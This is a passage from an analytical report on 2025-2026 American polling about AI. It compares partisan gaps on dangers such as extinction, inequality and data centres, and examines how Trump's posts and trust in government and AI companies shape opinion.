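Comparing answers to the same question from the same pollster avoids these problems. Since March, Reuters and Ipsos have asked whether AI is having a negative or positive effect on society. The share answering "negative" rose from 36% in August to 39% in the poll that ended on 20 September, the highest so far. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if the August poll was about as large, the margin of error on the change is about ±4 points. Worry probably didn't fall in the week after the posts, but it may not have risen either.

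The national figure can also stay steady when party leaders strongly influence their voters, because opposite shifts in the two parties can cancel out, as they did in Pew's surveys between 2023 and 2026. Testing for that influence with the Ipsos series would require the August and September answers for each party.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals worried that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026. Among conservatives, it went from 45% to 44%.

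The conservative figure does not fit the cue account well, because conservatives are more likely than other Americans to support Trump, and he had spent much of those three years promoting AI. Pew's and Fox's polls show that conservatives liked the technology more by 2026, yet about as many of them as before feared it could end humanity. Trump may have taught some of them to see benefits in AI without persuading them that the danger was imaginary. It is also possible that his promotion of AI reduced their worry while events increased it by about the same amount.

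Most of the 19-point rise among liberals probably came before Trump's posts, although it looks like opponents reacting against him. Concern among liberal Democrats in Pew's surveys had already risen 18 points between 2023 and June 2026. Pew asks about AI in daily life, so the two increases aren't strictly comparable, but they give little reason to suspect a large extra jump in September.

### The gap that was already open

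The party gap existed before the posts, and several pollsters had already measured it. Democrats were 13 points more pessimistic than Republicans in YouGov's May poll and 7 points more concerned in Pew's survey by the end of June.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's poll of February and March 2026 also asked people how worried they were that they could lose their job or some of their hours because of AI. Among Democrats, 14% were very worried and 23% somewhat worried, compared with 7% and 14% of Republicans. More Republicans than Democrats weren't working (33% against 27%), which lowers the Republican figure a little. Leaving those people out, 51% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans were at least somewhat worried, a 20-point gap half a year before Trump used the word "hoax" about AI.

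Trump could still have influenced his supporters earlier. He announced Stargate, a $500 billion AI infrastructure programme, in the first days of his second term, and Basu describes him as having favoured rapid AI development from the start. If his supporters had been following his lead since early 2025, the gap in June 2026 would already include that effect. His posts would then have added little, since the people most inclined to follow him would already have done so.

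September's polls therefore test only the effect of Trump's posts. If the posts had little effect, that would be a bad sign for his campaign against the "hoax", but his support for AI since 2025 might still have made Republicans warmer towards it.

The Republican group may also have changed between polls. Among likely voters, approval of Trump's work was 45% in the poll linked to the Future of Life Institute in February and 37% in *Trump and AI* in September. If some of the people who soured on him also stopped calling themselves Republicans, worry about AI could fall among the remaining Republicans without anyone changing their mind about AI, and it could look as if Trump had persuaded them.

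Annenberg could make a cleaner comparison by running a third wave of its survey. Its August 2026 topline report gives party results for two waves that asked the same core questions, the second from 16 June to 19 July. If a third wave used the same wording, its results could be compared with two measurements from before the posts. Splitting Republicans by MAGA support in all three waves would test the prediction that MAGA supporters moved most.

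### October

Democrats were still more worried than Republicans in October, at least about human extinction. In a poll that month by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of it, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The three groups were in the same order in YouGov's September poll, but also in May, before Trump's posts, so the order isn't evidence that the posts changed opinion.

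Most Republicans polled in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio still agreed that AI could eventually pose a risk to humanity's survival. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, and Guardrails Action, a group that campaigns for strong AI rules, surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters across the three states. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* reports that 59% of Republicans agreed in Iowa, 60% in Michigan and 54% in Ohio. Among all voters, the figures were 1 to 6 points higher, at 65%, 61% and 60%.

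These results are hard to compare with the 78% of Republicans who said yes to YouGov in July 2023. That poll was national, and agreement in it was higher among all voters as well as Republicans, so the difference is more likely to come from the place, the wording or the pollster than from Trump's influence on his own party. The October sponsors also had an interest in finding agreement.

Republicans could well have rejected the word "hoax" and still backed the president against new limits on AI. The October figures on extinction don't rule that out, because people may believe a risk is real and still prefer to take it. Public First's poll had already found many such people among Trump voters, with 61% seeing at least a moderate danger and 40% wanting development to continue.

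Trump seems to have been a weak messenger on AI. Krugman's *One More Reason Americans Hate AI* cites a Wall Street Journal poll from late October in which 28% of Americans wanted AI to move full speed ahead and only 7% trusted Trump's leadership in regulating it. If respondents had to pick the one person or body they trusted most, 7% would understate how many trusted him at all, but it is still a small fraction of the people who approve of his presidency.

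Krugman, an economist and a critic of Trump, thinks the president's advocacy probably makes AI look even worse to the public. This fits the part of the leader-cue account in which people react against leaders they oppose. In mid-September, 63% of Democrats said Trump put innovation first, compared with 42% of Republicans, so most Democrats saw a position they could react against. But their support for putting safety first was only 3 points higher than that of independents, who have much less reason to react against him.

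## The autumn 2026 polls: which dangers divide the parties and which do not

Most of the polls around Trump's September posts asked about one or two dangers each. Two larger polls followed within a month and asked about many, which lets readers compare the party gaps on different dangers. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, and ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October, both using probability panels. Democrats and Republicans were about equally keen for the government to keep AI under human control, but they were 30 points apart on whether AI brings a high risk of more economic inequality.

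### The dangers ranked

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives AP-NORC's results, and The Pulse of NH carries ABC's own report. The table also includes a poll on the environment that AP-NORC ran with the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago (EPIC) and published in September. Its 3,424 interviews took place in July, and part of the sample came from an opt-in panel (Labow, 2026, *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI*). The party figures for that poll are round numbers from Boston 25 News' *There's one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*.

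| Answer | Poll | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk that AI increases economic inequality | ABC, October | 54% | 66% | 57% | 36% | +30 |
| Extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment | AP-NORC and EPIC, July | 53% | about 67% | about 50% | about 40% | about +25 |
| Oppose a new data centre in their community | ABC, October | 72% | 81% | 76% | 58% | +23 |
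| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September | 64% | 76% | not given | 54% | +22 |
| AI is bad for society | ABC, October | 57% | 63% | 58% | 47% | +16 |
| High risk of human extinction | ABC, October | 33% | 40% | 34% | 24% | +16 |
| High risk that people lose the ability to make decisions without AI | ABC, October | 62% | 68% | 63% | 55% | +13 |
| Government should give high priority to human control of AI | AP-NORC, September | about 80% | similar | not given | similar | small |
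| Government should give high priority to protecting workers | AP-NORC, September | about 80% | similar | not given | similar | small |
| High risk that AI hacks secure computer systems | ABC, October | 73% | majority | not given | majority | not given |
| High risk that AI eliminates many jobs | ABC, October | 65% | majority | not given | majority | not given |

Neighbouring rows are too close to rank reliably, though a 30-point gap is clearly wider than a 16-point one. The margin of error on a party gap was a little under ±6 points in AP-NORC's larger April poll, so it is about ±6 in the September poll. In ABC's poll it is about ±5 points, or about ±7 where only half the sample answered.

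The two pollsters also seem to treat leaners differently. AP-NORC counts them with the parties. ABC's national figures fit its party figures best if about four in ten respondents were independents, which suggests that it counts leaners as independents. If so, its party groups contain only people who name a party outright, which probably widens its gaps. If every leaner answered like the average independent, regrouping them in AP-NORC's proportions would shrink ABC's gap on inequality from 30 points to about 22 and its gap on extinction from 16 to about 12. Most leaners probably answer more like the party they lean toward, so the real adjustment should be smaller. Inequality would still divide the parties more than extinction does, but it might not divide them more than the pace of AI development.

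ABC reports only that majorities in every party group saw a high risk of hacking and of job losses, so the gap between the parties could still be wide. On jobs, if independents matched the 65% national figure, Democrats could be at 79% and Republicans at 51%. Pew's June poll points to a narrower gap, with the parties only 7 points apart on job losses. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 7 in 10 adults expected AI to cut jobs, with the youngest adults the most pessimistic.

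The parties differ more about whether new jobs will replace the lost ones. In ABC's poll, 60% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans saw little or no chance that AI would create many new jobs. But only 17% of Republicans saw a big chance.

### Old party issues

Inequality and the environment divided Democrats and Republicans long before AI did. In the July poll, 92% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans believed that climate change is happening. People who doubt that have less reason to worry about AI's electricity use, whatever they think of AI itself. Neither party has a settled position on hacking.

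The results by income support this reading for inequality. ABC found that similar majorities at every income level saw a high risk that AI would increase inequality. If people were answering from their own economic position, rich and poor should have differed. The gap between the parties was 30 points, so the answers probably come from what people already thought about inequality.

AP-NORC's list of priorities also shows the parties dividing on some aims and not others. Respondents rated how important several aims were for the government's approach to AI. Democrats were more likely to give high importance to minimising environmental harm, while Republicans were more likely to give it to growing the economy and competing with countries like China, according to the Los Angeles Times. Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to give high importance to human control, protecting workers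 and promoting innovation. Respondents rated every aim on the same scale, so the differences must come from the subjects.

Protecting workers is hard to classify by party. Labour rights have long been a Democratic theme, but Trump has also courted workers for a decade. The question leaves "protection" undefined, so each party's supporters can imagine the version they like, whether stronger unions, retraining or tariffs.

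Earlier polls are a bigger problem for this explanation, because the gaps were not always there. In December 2025 Fox News found no party gap on whether AI would widen income inequality. In AP-NORC's 2025 environment poll, Democrats worried more than Republicans about every industry, but EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* reports that the gap was smallest for AI, at 13 points. If the party divide over AI simply came from the older one over the environment, it should have been wide from the start.

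The party gap in concern about AI's effect on the environment roughly doubled in a year, mostly because Democrats became more worried. About half of them were highly concerned in 2025, and about two thirds were in July 2026. Concern also rose from 38% to 60% among adults under 30, who had been no more worried than other age groups. It may have taken a year of news about data centres for people to connect AI with the environment, and Democrats' existing environmental concerns then gave them a reason to object to AI.

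The change on inequality may be partly due to wording. ABC asked about inequality in a list of risks, and Republicans may agree with Democrats that AI will make some people much richer than others without considering that a high risk.

### Extinction and pace

Old party disputes can't explain how Democrats and Republicans view extinction or the speed of AI development, because neither was a party issue before AI. In July 2023 Democrats and Republicans were almost equally likely to tell YouGov that AI could eventually threaten the human race.

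A rival explanation is that the parties divide where Trump has taken a side, and that old arguments about the environment matter less. He has called the danger of extinction a hoax, opposed slowing AI down and promoted data centres, and the parties differ widely on all three.

Answers about the pace of AI are the best evidence for this. From 29 May to 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. Its poll three weeks earlier had also found the parties fairly close. In AP-NORC's September poll, the share was roughly the same among Democrats but 12 to 14 points lower among Republicans. Part of that drop could come from the difference between the two panels, but the party gap on pace probably widened over the summer or in September, mostly because of the change among Republicans.

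The 16-point gap on extinction is weaker evidence, because the gap is the same size on whether AI is bad for society, a question about no particular danger. Democrats have a worse opinion of AI in general, and that alone could produce a gap this wide on any danger a pollster mentioned. The gap on losing the ability to make decisions was nearly as wide, at 13 points, although Trump's posts were not about that.

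The results on inequality and human control fit the rival reading least well. The parties were furthest apart on inequality, which was not the subject of Trump's quarrel with the AI companies. Less than two weeks after he ridiculed the idea that AI might destroy humanity, Republicans were about as likely as Democrats to want the government to keep AI under human control. Some Republicans may have been thinking of self-driving cars or of a human checking a medical diagnosis. Still, if Trump's supporters had concluded that there was nothing to control, they should have given human control less priority.

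If Trump's position matters, MAGA Republicans should also differ from other Republicans. ABC's report gives separate figures for the two groups on Trump's handling of AI, which 80% of MAGA Republicans and 49% of non-MAGA Republicans approved of, but not on any of the dangers. Since about 6 in 10 Republicans were MAGA, about 68% of all Republicans approved. Only 40% had approved in the *Trump and AI* poll a month earlier, when another 42% said they weren't sure. Republicans who have no firm view of his AI policy mostly seem to side with him when a pollster makes it harder to abstain.

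### Agreement that there is some risk

The University of Wisconsin–Madison survey *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) seems at first to contradict all this. It found that 85.2% of Democrats, 86.8% of independents and 84.2% of Republicans see at least some risk in AI, and it describes AI as a relatively nonpartisan subject.

People who think AI is about as dangerous as cars could say it poses "at least some risk", and so could people who expect it to kill everyone. The parties differ more when polls ask about greater risks. Public First's September survey found an 11-point gap between Harris and Trump voters on whether AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. ABC found a 16-point gap between Democrats and Republicans on whether the risk of extinction is high, with Democrats about 1.7 times as likely to say it is. The three surveys asked about different things, so the comparison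 is rough, but Democrats and Republicans seem to disagree mostly about how large the danger is and seldom about whether there is any.

Democrats and Republicans take opposite sides when asked to weigh AI's benefits against its harms. In ABC's poll, 63% of Democrats called AI bad for society, while Republicans narrowly called it good, by 51% to 47%. 57% of Republicans said AI was good for them personally, while 55% of Democrats said it was bad for them.

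Some of that difference comes from Republicans' greater hopes for AI. When ABC asked about benefits, 41% of Republicans saw a big chance that AI would lead to American dominance in the technology, compared with 25% of Democrats, and 42% of Republicans saw a big chance that it would make everyday tasks easier, compared with 29% of Democrats. These gaps are as wide as the ones on extinction and decision-making. So a Republican who fears AI as much as a Democrat does may still rate it better overall, as many MAGA supporters appeared to do in the Fox News polls.

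In the Wisconsin survey, 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. At least 21% must therefore have agreed with both.

### Where independents stand

In ABC's poll, independents were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on every danger for which the report gives figures for all three groups. On extinction, inequality, decision-making and the answer "bad for society", the independent figure was between 60% and 70% of the way from the Republican figure to the Democratic one.

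NBC News had found much the same in an earlier survey (Allan Smith, *Poll: Majority of voters say risks of AI outweigh the benefits*, 2026). Independents viewed AI negatively by 48% to 26%, which put them between Democrats (56% to 20%) and the evenly split Republicans. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's February and March survey, 45% of Democrats, 42% of independents and 38% of Republicans rated AI's impact as negative (*AI W38 Topline*, 2026). Only 162 independents answered, so that order could be due to chance.

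Independents look different in some other polls. They were slightly more negative than Democrats in the April Fox poll, but in YouGov's late May poll they were the least likely to say that AI was advancing too quickly, at 59%.

Much of this depends on how easy a poll makes it to have no opinion. In YouGov's poll, about 21% of independents chose none of "too quickly", "about the right pace" and "too slowly", compared with about 8% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans. Among people who did choose one, 77% of Democrats, 75% of independents and 69% of Republicans chose "too quickly". Independents with a view were therefore about as worried as Democrats. The general questions in the Fox and ABC polls left almost nobody in the middle, and in both polls independents were about as worried as Democrats or more so.

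How a poll groups leaners also matters. In the July environment poll, about half of independents were highly concerned, slightly closer to Republicans than to Democrats. If AP-NORC grouped leaners with the parties, as it usually does, the remaining independents were mostly people who pay little attention to politics and may never have thought about AI's use of electricity.

Independents were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. On inequality, Democrats were 9 points above independents and Republicans were 21 points below. On extinction, the gaps were 6 and 10 points. If Democrats had been exaggerating their fears to oppose Trump, they should have been the outliers, but Republicans were. This argument isn't conclusive, because 75% of independents disapproved of Trump's handling of AI and some of them may have been reacting against him too.

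### Why data centres are a separate matter

Opposition to data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, has moved separately from views of AI, though it is sometimes taken as a measure of them. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that 61% of adults opposed new data centres in their area in summer 2026, up 12 points since February and March. Views of AI more broadly stayed stable over the same months.

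Opponents of data centers give mostly local reasons. In the New York Times and Siena University survey of early September, 32% named water use or the environment as their biggest worry and 21% the effect on local communities and resources, while 18% cited a general distrust or dislike of AI, according to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026). Someone who uses a chatbot every day can still oppose a nearby data center that pushes up electricity bills.

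In ABC's poll, 51% of Republicans called AI good for society and 58% opposed a data centre in their community, so at least 9% held both views.

The party gap on data centres is no narrower than on most of the dangers. In ABC's poll, it was 23 points on a centre in the respondent's own community. *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, a Czech news report from iDNES.cz on the same poll, puts opposition to new centres anywhere in the country at 76% of Democrats and about half of Republicans, a gap of about 25 points. In the Times and Siena survey, the gap between 2024 Harris and Trump voters was 28 points. Data centres stand out because most Republicans also oppose having one nearby, even though the president promotes them.

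MAGA supporters are the group most favourable to data centres, but location matters to them as well. ABC found that 53% of MAGA Republicans supported building more data centres in the United States. In September, the University of Massachusetts Amherst asked 1,000 people about data centres in their own communities, and only 25% of the strongest MAGA supporters were in favour, while 42% were opposed (UMass Poll, *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction*, 2026). Republicans as a whole were opposed by 52% to 18%. By then, Republican-governed Texas and Democratic-governed New York had both paused permits for large data centres.

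## Trust in government and in AI companies

People may fear AI less when they trust whoever is in charge of it. Distrust of a government run by the other party would then explain why Republicans worried more than Democrats under Joe Biden and why Democrats worry more under Trump.

One argument is that Americans trust the federal government more when their own party holds the White House, and that people who distrust the government, or the companies it should oversee, see more danger in AI. If so, the party more worried about AI should change whenever the presidency changes parties. Polls support the first claim very strongly. The evidence linking distrust to fear of AI is weaker, and Pew's yearly series covers only one change of president.

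### Trust changes with the president

Gallup's *U.S. Trust in Government Depends Upon Party Control* (2025) compares September 2024, under Biden, with September 2025, under Trump. Over that year, the share of Republicans who trusted the executive branch rose 83 points to 92%, while the share among Democrats fell to 4%. The average gap between the parties grew from 26 points in the 1970s to 80 points this decade, mainly because average trust among supporters of the party out of the White House fell from 49% to 7%.

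Other wordings give smaller swings. According to the Partnership for Public Service's *The State of Public Trust in Government 2025* (2025), trust in the federal government rose from 10% to 42% among Republicans in a year and fell from 39% to 31% among Democrats. "Executive branch" probably makes people think of the president more than "federal government" does.

### Confidence in AI regulation under two presidents

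In 2024 and again in February 2026, Pew asked how confident people were that the government would regulate AI effectively and that American companies would develop and use it responsibly. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers from the later survey of 5,119 adults. In March 2025, Pew asked a separate sample of 3,605 adults how much they trusted "the U.S." to regulate AI (Anderson and Bishop).

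| Pew question | Date | All | Republicans | Democrats | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% | −16 |
| Little or no trust in the U.S. to regulate AI | March 2025 | 47% | 38% | 56% | +18 |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | February 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% | +13 |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% | −1 |
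| Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly | February 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% | +12 |

The party gap in trust in government swung by 29 points between 2024 and 2026, and 20 of those points came from Democrats. The margin of error on each party gap in 2026 is only about ±3 points. The national figure for AI companies stayed at 59% because Republicans became more confident and Democrats less confident.

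Even with Trump in office, 61% of Republicans doubted that the government could regulate AI, although nearly all Republicans told Gallup that they trusted the executive branch. Many may doubt that any government can regulate AI, or may think of Congress and the agencies when asked about the government.

In March 2025, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI and only 36% trusted the United States, so their doubts were not about regulators in general. Among Republicans, 33% trusted the EU and 54% trusted the United States.

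The March 2025 question was worded differently, so its 18-point gap isn't directly comparable with the other two figures. But it shows that the parties were already far apart on trust nine weeks after Trump took office. That June, they were equally concerned about AI in daily life, so if distrust raises concern, it seems to do so slowly. Republicans had been 9 points more concerned in August 2024, however, so a defender of the trust explanation could argue that the reversal was already more than half complete by June 2025.

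### Company reputations

Republicans and Democrats have also moved apart in their views of some AI companies. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of company reputations, Republicans rated OpenAI 1 point higher than Democrats did in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026.

Axios (2026) explains how Harris calculates the scores. In December 2025 the firm asked 6,226 people to name the two companies with the best reputations and the two with the worst. It then asked 18,523 people to rate the 100 companies named most often, in a second online survey from 13 February to 3 March 2026. Respondents rated only companies they were very or somewhat familiar with, on dimensions such as trust and character. About 325 people rated each company, and a formula combined their ratings into one score.

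Axios says that each person rated three companies on seven dimensions, but The Harris Poll (2026) says two companies on six. Harris's version fits the other numbers better. If 18,523 people rate two companies each, every company gets about 370 ratings, and with three it would get more than 550. The 2024 poll had nine dimensions, according to Axios (2024). In 2026 Harris dropped four (growth, innovation, values and good causes) and added one (relevance), which leaves six.

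The change of method makes the rise from 1 to 12 points slightly less certain. Harris reports that the new model altered overall scores by only 0.1 points on average, but the gap between the parties could have changed more, because the new score leaves out whether a company has good values, and Republicans and Democrats may well disagree about that.

Sampling error also matters, because 325 raters might include about 120 from each party. If individual ratings typically differ from the average by 20 points, the margin of error is about ±5 points for a party gap and about ±7 for the change in that gap since 2024. So OpenAI's gap very probably widened, though the true increase could be as small as 4 points.

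A 12-point gap is large for this poll. The average gap among the ten companies with the best reputations was 2.3 points, Axios reports. OpenAI ranked 68th overall in 2024, according to Axios' *X vs. Nvidia* (2024), and 68th again in 2026.

The party gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, TikTok and X, but The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026) lists IBM, Reddit and Apple as politically neutral. IBM and Apple both sell AI products, so selling AI isn't enough to divide the parties over a company. Views of X, Meta and TikTok may have changed for reasons unrelated to AI, since Elon Musk owns X and most people know Meta and TikTok for their social networks.

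Anthropic ranked 15th, with a gap of only 1 point. Earlier in the year, the Trump administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products after the company refused to let the government use them for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The even ratings are consistent with the idea that Republicans become more favorable to AI companies that get along with Trump. But Harris first included Anthropic in 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026), so the poll can't show whether Republicans' opinion of it changed.

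Many Republicans also had no opinion of Anthropic. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) reports a March survey of 2,187 registered voters in which 47% had heard of Anthropic and 74% had heard of OpenAI. Democrats were 20 points more likely than Republicans to have heard of Anthropic and 10 points more likely to have heard of OpenAI. Harris asks only people familiar with a company to rate it, so the Republicans who rated Anthropic were probably unusually well informed.

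Part of the shift may be about business in general. Morning Consult's *How Trust in America's Institutions Is Shifting in 2025* (2025) found Republicans 15 points more likely than Democrats to trust corporate America, a record in its polling. Democrats still trusted Silicon Valley more than Republicans did, but the gap had shrunk from 15 points in 2023 to 4.

### Whether distrust raises fear

People who trusted governments and AI companies saw less danger in AI, according to a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) used the survey in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*. They measured perceived risk by averaging agreement with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm the respondent, people in the United States, and future generations.

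Perceived risk correlated at −0.31 with trust in governments and −0.39 with trust in companies, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relation. Trust in governments therefore accounts for about 10% of the variation in perceived risk, and trust in companies for about 15%. When Bullock and colleagues combined trust in governments with two questions about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, the correlation shrank to −0.12. So people who trusted governments tended to perceive less risk, but people who believed governments could regulate AI probably did not.

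These correlations allow a rough estimate of how much the change in trust could explain. If the correlation of −0.31 is entirely causal and also holds for Pew's questions, people who lack confidence in the government would be about 31 points more likely to be concerned about AI. The party gap in confidence swung by 29 points between 2024 and 2026, which would move the gap in concern by about 9 points (31% of 29). The gap in concern actually moved by 16 points between August 2024 and June 2026, so trust in government could explain at most a little over half of the reversal. Adding trust in companies would raise that share only somewhat, because largely the same people trusted both governments and companies.

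The true share is probably lower, because some of the correlation has other causes. People who trusted governments and companies also tended to trust chatbots and robots. Some people may be more trusting in general and would report less fear even if no institution had reassured them.

Comparing changes in trust with changes in concern, group by group, is another way to check the link. The trust figures in the table are from Pew Research Center's *Trust in government by party and ideology* and give the share of each group who trust the government in Washington to do what is right always or most of the time. The last column repeats the change in each group's concern about AI from 2023 to 2026.

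| Group | Trust, June 2023 | Trust, September 2025 | Change in trust | Change in AI concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 23% | 5% | −18 | +18 |
| Conservative and moderate Democrats | 27% | 14% | −13 | not significant |
| Moderate and liberal Republicans | 14% | 25% | +11 | not significant |
| Conservative Republicans | 4% | 26% | +22 | −14 |

Trust and concern both changed most among liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans. Conservative and moderate Democrats lost 13 points of trust, almost three quarters as much as liberals did, but Pew found no significant change in their concern, which should have risen by about 13 points if it followed trust closely. Losing trust in the government may raise concern only among people who already connect AI with politics.

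Worry about AI could also lower trust. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous may report little confidence in government because they doubt that any government could manage it. That can't explain the changes in trust in government after 2024, which included an 83-point rise in Republicans' trust in the executive branch. It is a better explanation for trust in AI companies. The Harris Poll attributes Democrats' growing scepticism of these companies largely to worries about lost jobs, economic disruption and the concentration of power.

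A third possibility is that distrust and worry both follow from people's reaction to Trump, who favours rapid AI development. People who dislike him could come to doubt his regulators and dislike the technology he promotes, without either attitude causing the other. Polls from 2025 and 2026 can't rule this out, because Trump was both promoting AI and in charge of regulating it. Polls taken under a president who had promised to restrain AI would separate the two explanations. That president's supporters should worry less about AI if trust in government reduces worry, and more if they adopt the president's opinion.

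### Wanting more from a government one doubts

The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI in February–March and June–July 2026, and 1,241 people answered both surveys. In the center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), the political scientist Matt Levendusky called concern about AI "bipartisan". Majorities in both parties said the government had done too little to regulate AI, but Democrats were far more likely to say so.

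| Annenberg question | Survey | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamala Harris would have regulated AI better than Trump | Feb–March | 73% | 43% | 8% | +65 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Feb–March | 77% | 61% | 53% | +24 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | June–July | 80% | 61% | 58% | +22 |
| Worried about own job or hours (employed people only) | Feb–March | 50% | 41% | 32% | +18 |
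| AI will be bad for employment and jobs | June–July | 66% | 57% | 50% | +16 |
| AI's impact on the country will be negative | June–July | 41% | 46% | 36% | +5 |
| Used AI many times or almost every day in the past month | June–July | 33% | 35% | 34% | −1 |

The margin of error is about ±7 or ±8 points for most of these gaps, about ±9 for worry about one's own job, and wider for any comparison with independents, of whom there were only about 160. The results for independents also depend on who is counted as independent. In its first report on the February–March survey, Annenberg counted 115 independents, and 72% of them said the government had done too little. Its later report also included people who gave no party, and the share fell to 61%.

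The parties were furthest apart when the question named Trump, less far apart on what the government had done, and close on what AI would do to the country. This suggests that much of people's distrust is of politicians and doesn't affect their view of the technology. If distrust directly made people more afraid of AI, the gap on AI's impact should be closer in size to the gap on regulation.

Annenberg presented the question about Harris as a sign that AI is less polarising than other issues, because 24% of respondents expected her to do about the same as Trump, the highest share for any of the eight issues tested. The 65-point gap on AI was also the smallest of the eight, but only one point smaller than the gap on lowering the cost of prescription drugs.

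In February 2026, Pew found that 74% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. At about the same time, 77% told Annenberg that the government had done too little to regulate AI, so at least half of Democrats must hold both views. They probably lack confidence because they expect this administration not to try, rather than because they think regulation doesn't work.

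Greater use of AI can't explain why Republicans are calmer about it, because the parties used it about equally in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's figures. In the spring Republicans were only 5 points more likely to use it frequently, a difference well within chance, and by summer the parties used it equally often. People who use AI do tend to have a better opinion of it. Among those who had never used it, 54% expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29% of frequent users, and the center found that the difference remained after accounting for party, age, education and income.

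Job worry is harder to connect with trust in regulators, because it concerns the respondent's own employer. The Harris Poll found a smaller gap in the same direction, with 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expecting AI to harm their career opportunities and wages, Axios reports. Trust in the president could still matter, because Republicans tend to feel better about the economy when a Republican is president and so may also feel safer in their jobs. In October 2026, 49% of people uneasy about their own finances or the national economy were more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 29% of those who felt confident, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

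### Independents, who trust neither party

The trust explanation can account for independents, who are sometimes treated as a problem for it because they worry about AI as much as many Democrats do and have no party in or out of power. Gallup found that their trust in government barely changed between 2024 and 2025, and that in both years it was closer to the trust of the party out of power. If distrust raises fear, independents should worry about as much as whichever party is in opposition. In ABC's October 2026 poll, they were nearer to Democrats than to Republicans on every danger with figures for all three groups.

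Independents worry about AI too, but they are less likely than Democrats to want the government to do more. In Annenberg's summer poll, they were 3 points more likely than Republicans, and 19 points less likely than Democrats, to say the government had done too little. In Navigator's October poll, 56% of independents wanted more regulation, compared with 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats. Independents may be as doubtful about regulators as they are about AI.

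Not many Americans, inside or outside the parties, trust either party on AI. In December 2025, Navigator Research found that 23% of Americans trusted Democrats more on AI and 25% trusted Republicans more, while a majority trusted neither or didn't know. An NBC News survey a few months later also found little trust in either party, according to The Washington Times. When Fox News asked voters in April to choose between the parties, independents preferred Democrats by 54% to 46%, a narrow lead for the opposition under an unpopular president. By late September, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on the issue, the Los Angeles Times reported.

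Navigator also asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts came first, with 48%, ahead of a new federal agency with 33%. Only 21% chose AI companies, and 17% trusted none of the options. Shortly before the poll, Trump announced that six leading AI developers had agreed to voluntary safety principles. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* (2026) reports that the principles included working with independent auditors but set no penalty for companies that don't comply. The agreement thus relied partly on independent experts, the group respondents trusted most, but left compliance up to the companies.

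Trust may help determine which party worries more about AI, but it can't explain the jump in concern in both parties between 2022 and 2023, when the president stayed the same.

### MAGA supporters, who trust Trump and still fear losing control

In the Fox polls, MAGA supporters were unusually confident in the government's ability to regulate AI but no less afraid than other voters of losing control to AI. This suggests that trust in those in charge does not reduce every kind of fear.

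Conservative Republicans came to trust the federal government more and to worry less about AI in daily life. But in YouGov's polls, conservatives were about as worried in September 2026 as in 2023 that AI would end humanity.

The difference may arise because some voters trust Trump's officials to deal with scams, privacy or unfair hiring software, but doubt that any official could stop a machine more capable than people. That danger could also come under a later president whom they trust less.

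People who trust Trump don't always trust him on AI. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended in early October 2026, a third of Republicans said his administration had not taken the risks of AI seriously enough or at all, as did 57% of all registered voters. Some of those Republicans are probably MAGA supporters, though the published results don't show MAGA supporters separately.

Fox asked about confidence in regulation in January and about losing control several weeks later, with different samples. Asking the same people both questions could show whether MAGA supporters who trust the government to regulate AI fear losing control less than those who don't.

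## Testing the explanations: survey experiments and statistical studies

Asking the same people about trust and fear would show whether the two go together, but not whether one causes the other, since loyalty to Trump could cause both. Survey experiments and regressions give better evidence about causes than an ordinary poll does. In a survey experiment, researchers vary one thing at random and compare the answers. In a regression, they estimate how much party still matters among people who are similar in age, schooling and other respects.

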